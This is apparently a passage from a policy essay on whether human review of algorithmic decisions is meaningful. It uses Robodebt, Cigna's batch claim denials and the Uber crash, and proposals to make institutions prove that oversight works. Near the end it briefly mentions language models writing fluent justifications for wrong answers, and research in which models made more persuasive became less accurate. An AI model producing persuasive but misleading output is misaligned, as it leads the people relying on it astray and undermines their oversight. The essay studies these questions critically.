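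An office can test whether its officers decide independently by having them decide some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. If, without seeing it, they refuse 60% of the applicants the software recommends refusing, but refuse 95% after seeing it, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. Those decisions might be better, but the office could hardly claim that its officers made them independently.

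Britain now has its own version of these rights. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026, people facing a significant decision based solely on automated processing have had the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them.

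If a two-minute check counts as meaningful human involvement, adding a reviewer could take away a claimant's rights under this law without making the decision any more accurate. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states in its guidance on hiring that human involvement has to cover every candidate, not just those with high scores, and that helping to design the scoring model isn't enough. An employer whose recruiters read only the top applications is therefore still rejecting everyone else automatically.

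### What meaningful involvement takes

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the same problem in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

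These recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

The EDPS gives more detailed advice on making oversight work. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, which concern the overseer's understanding, agency, power to intervene and intentions, but places much of the responsibility for meeting them on the employer. Staff need enough time for each case, stable working conditions and training that includes examples of the system failing. They also need to know that their employer won't punish them for overriding the system. For critical decisions, the EDPS suggests having two people assess the case separately.

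A European Commission study described by the EDPS shows why the employer matters. In experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so giving such staff more authority would not by itself make decisions fairer.

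The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to apply oversight accordingly. This presumption fits well with the SCHUFA judgment, though the EDPS isn't offering a legal interpretation. The presumption also gives organisations a reason to find out how much their reviewers contribute.

### Signing off decisions at volume

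Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff process automated decisions under pressure. Between 2016 and 2019, it tried to recover welfare payments that the government believed people shouldn't have received. It worked like this:

1. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records.
2. Where it lacked details of when someone had earned the money, it spread the annual total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
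3. If the average was higher than the person had reported while on benefits, the system calculated a debt, and the person had to show that it was wrong.

Suppose a woman was unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reported earning nothing, then found a job and earned A$26,000 over the other 13 fortnights of the year. The system would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An employee who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake. To correct the error, the employee would have to question the method and have the authority to reject it.

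According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Management had set performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. The next year it promised to repay about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. In 2023 a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from relatives of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

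The commission directed its main criticism at ministers and senior officials, not at the staff who processed the notices, although those staff had been the last human check. It referred some people for further investigation. Taxpayers paid for the refunds.

The EDPS gives no time per case or approval rate for Robodebt, but journalists have reported review times at an American health insurer, Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment, and doctors signed off the denials in batches.

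Signing off on 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. ProPublica didn't report how often the doctors overruled the software, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decision.

Patients faced bills for care they had expected their insurance to cover. Cigna said the process checked claims only after treatment and didn't deny anyone care. That limits the medical harm but doesn't make the review more thorough. Patients later sued Cigna, not the doctors who had signed the denials.

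### The moral crumple zone

In other cases, the operator takes most of the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that this distraction had stopped her from reacting in time, and that Uber's design hadn't done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

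She could have put the phone away and watched the road. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that mostly drove itself and be ready to take over within seconds, a job that people do badly. Elish makes this point about the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves after its automated systems failed. Punishing the operator doesn't fix the design of such a job.

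In the benefits office, a fair investigation would compare how much blame each person gets with how much control they had. An officer who ignored an obvious error deserves some blame. The manager who allowed two minutes per file probably deserves more, because that choice affected every application. The EDPS likewise recommends looking for root causes instead of asking only why the operator didn't intervene.

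Companies can similarly shift responsibility onto one another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks.

### Does a named person still help?

Supporters of human review can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. If an officer's name is on a refusal, the claimant knows whom to ask for reasons, a court can call that officer as a witness, and the officer has a personal stake in being able to defend the decision. A society might reasonably want this accountability even if officers correct no more errors than they introduce.

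This is a good argument for making someone answer for the decision, but that person doesn't have to be the one who approved it. A claimant needs an official who can explain the refusal and change it. The public needs to know which director chose the software and accepted its error rate. An officer who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may be unable to explain or change a refusal, or to answer for the choice of software. A named officer without real control may just take the blame for the system's failures.

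Appeals are more useful, because the tribunal can look closely at a disputed case, but many people never appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal this kind of denial. If the benefits office wrongly refused 1,000 people and 5% of them appealed, the tribunal would see 50 cases. If it corrected 80% of those, 40 people would be helped and 960 would still be without the support they were entitled to.

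Appeals can help the other 960 if the office treats each successful one as evidence about similar cases. The government didn't do this with Robodebt. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging didn't prove a debt, but the government kept using the method on other people until 2019.

A named reviewer may weaken accountability under the new British rules if their involvement is enough to remove the safeguards for automated decisions. Claimants would still have other protections, since many benefits decisions carry a separate right of appeal and courts expect officials to take reasonable steps to gather the information they need. But someone's right to contest a decision should not depend on whether an officer briefly looked at it first.

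### Making institutions prove that oversight works

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that governments should stop assuming that human oversight works. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. As Crick summarises, Green found that the policies often depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Such policies can also make a flawed system look safe, which helps an agency justify using it.

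Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by Laux, that organisations should justify their systems in detailed reports and publish the results of tests on their human oversight.

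In the benefits office, this would mean that managers use old applications with known answers to find out whether review reduces errors before they buy the software and tell officers to watch out for its errors. If the officers made the software's results worse, the managers would have to change the review or choose a different safeguard.

The proposal has drawbacks. A small council might not be able to afford a good test, and a vendor's results from another council may not apply to its own staff and claimants. Officers who know they are in a trial may be more careful than they will be a year later, so the office would have to repeat the test after launch, for example by planting errors.

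Green's test could also hold new systems to a higher standard than the decisions they replace. The Los Angeles court in the default judgment study was already approving some seriously defective requests without AI. If the court had to prove that a new AI-assisted review works but not that its existing review does, the rule could keep the worse review in place. The test is therefore most useful when the institution also measures its current process.

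An institution may also want oversight for reasons other than accuracy, in which case it should state those reasons and test whether oversight serves them. If the purpose is to let claimants challenge decisions, the institution could measure how many of them understand the reasons for a refusal, how long an appeal takes, and whether successful appeals lead to changes for other people. An institution that claims oversight provides dignity or accountability should still provide evidence.

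### Does checking general-purpose AI defeat its purpose?

Relins and Birks (2026) make a more radical objection in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They focus on policing, where forces are starting to use language models to summarise evidence, write reports and sort incoming cases.

They think human oversight can work for narrow AI, which does one well-defined task. For example, a system might compare two faces and give the probability that they match. Researchers can measure its error rate, and an officer can add information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in another city. The officer only has to check whether the result makes sense, not how the system calculated it.

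General-purpose AI can instead write the whole analysis that the officer would have written. Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in it, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or work it out, which means doing the job that the AI was supposed to save. They conclude that it is incoherent to promise both the full time savings of automation and meaningful human review of the same work.

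Relins and Birks assume that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, which is often false. In the default judgment study, for example, law students worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant that cited the relevant pages. Relins and Birks can't exclude this assistant as a narrow tool, because it ran on a general-purpose model, and they say that anything built on such a model should count as general-purpose AI, however specific its task.

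But the students had a checklist of legal requirements, whereas there is no fixed list of what a police summary must contain. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a case file and 20 minutes to summarise it. If AI wrote the summary almost instantly, the officer might check each sentence against the file in 15 minutes, saving 65 of the 80 minutes. But a summary could leave out an earlier assault even if every sentence in it were true, and the officer would have to read the whole file to be confident of noticing the omission. If comparing the file with the summary then takes another five minutes, the AI saves only 15 minutes.

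Relins and Birks are therefore right that when the danger is that a summary has left out a fact, a proper check can take most of the time saved. It doesn't always take all of it, so "incoherent" is too strong. A force could also check a sample of summaries thoroughly and accept the rest. That would save more time, but the officers would then be over the loop, and the force couldn't claim that someone had verified every summary.

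Relins and Birks distinguish relying on a language model from the way senior officers already rely on junior colleagues' reports without redoing the work. They argue that a colleague's reasoning gives some clue to the quality of their conclusions, while a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 people, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results are a good reason not to judge a summary by how well it reads, but they don't show that more persuasive police summaries are less accurate, because police can ask a model for a summary without training or prompting it to persuade.

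Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific policing tasks. Like Green, they put the burden of proof on the institution. Forces could gather much of the evidence from closed cases during a pause. Experienced investigators could list the facts each summary must include, and officers could then summarise the files with and without AI. Forces could compare how long each method took and how many of those facts were missing. This would show whether AI still saves time when officers review its summaries carefully, and whether officers working alone leave out just as much.
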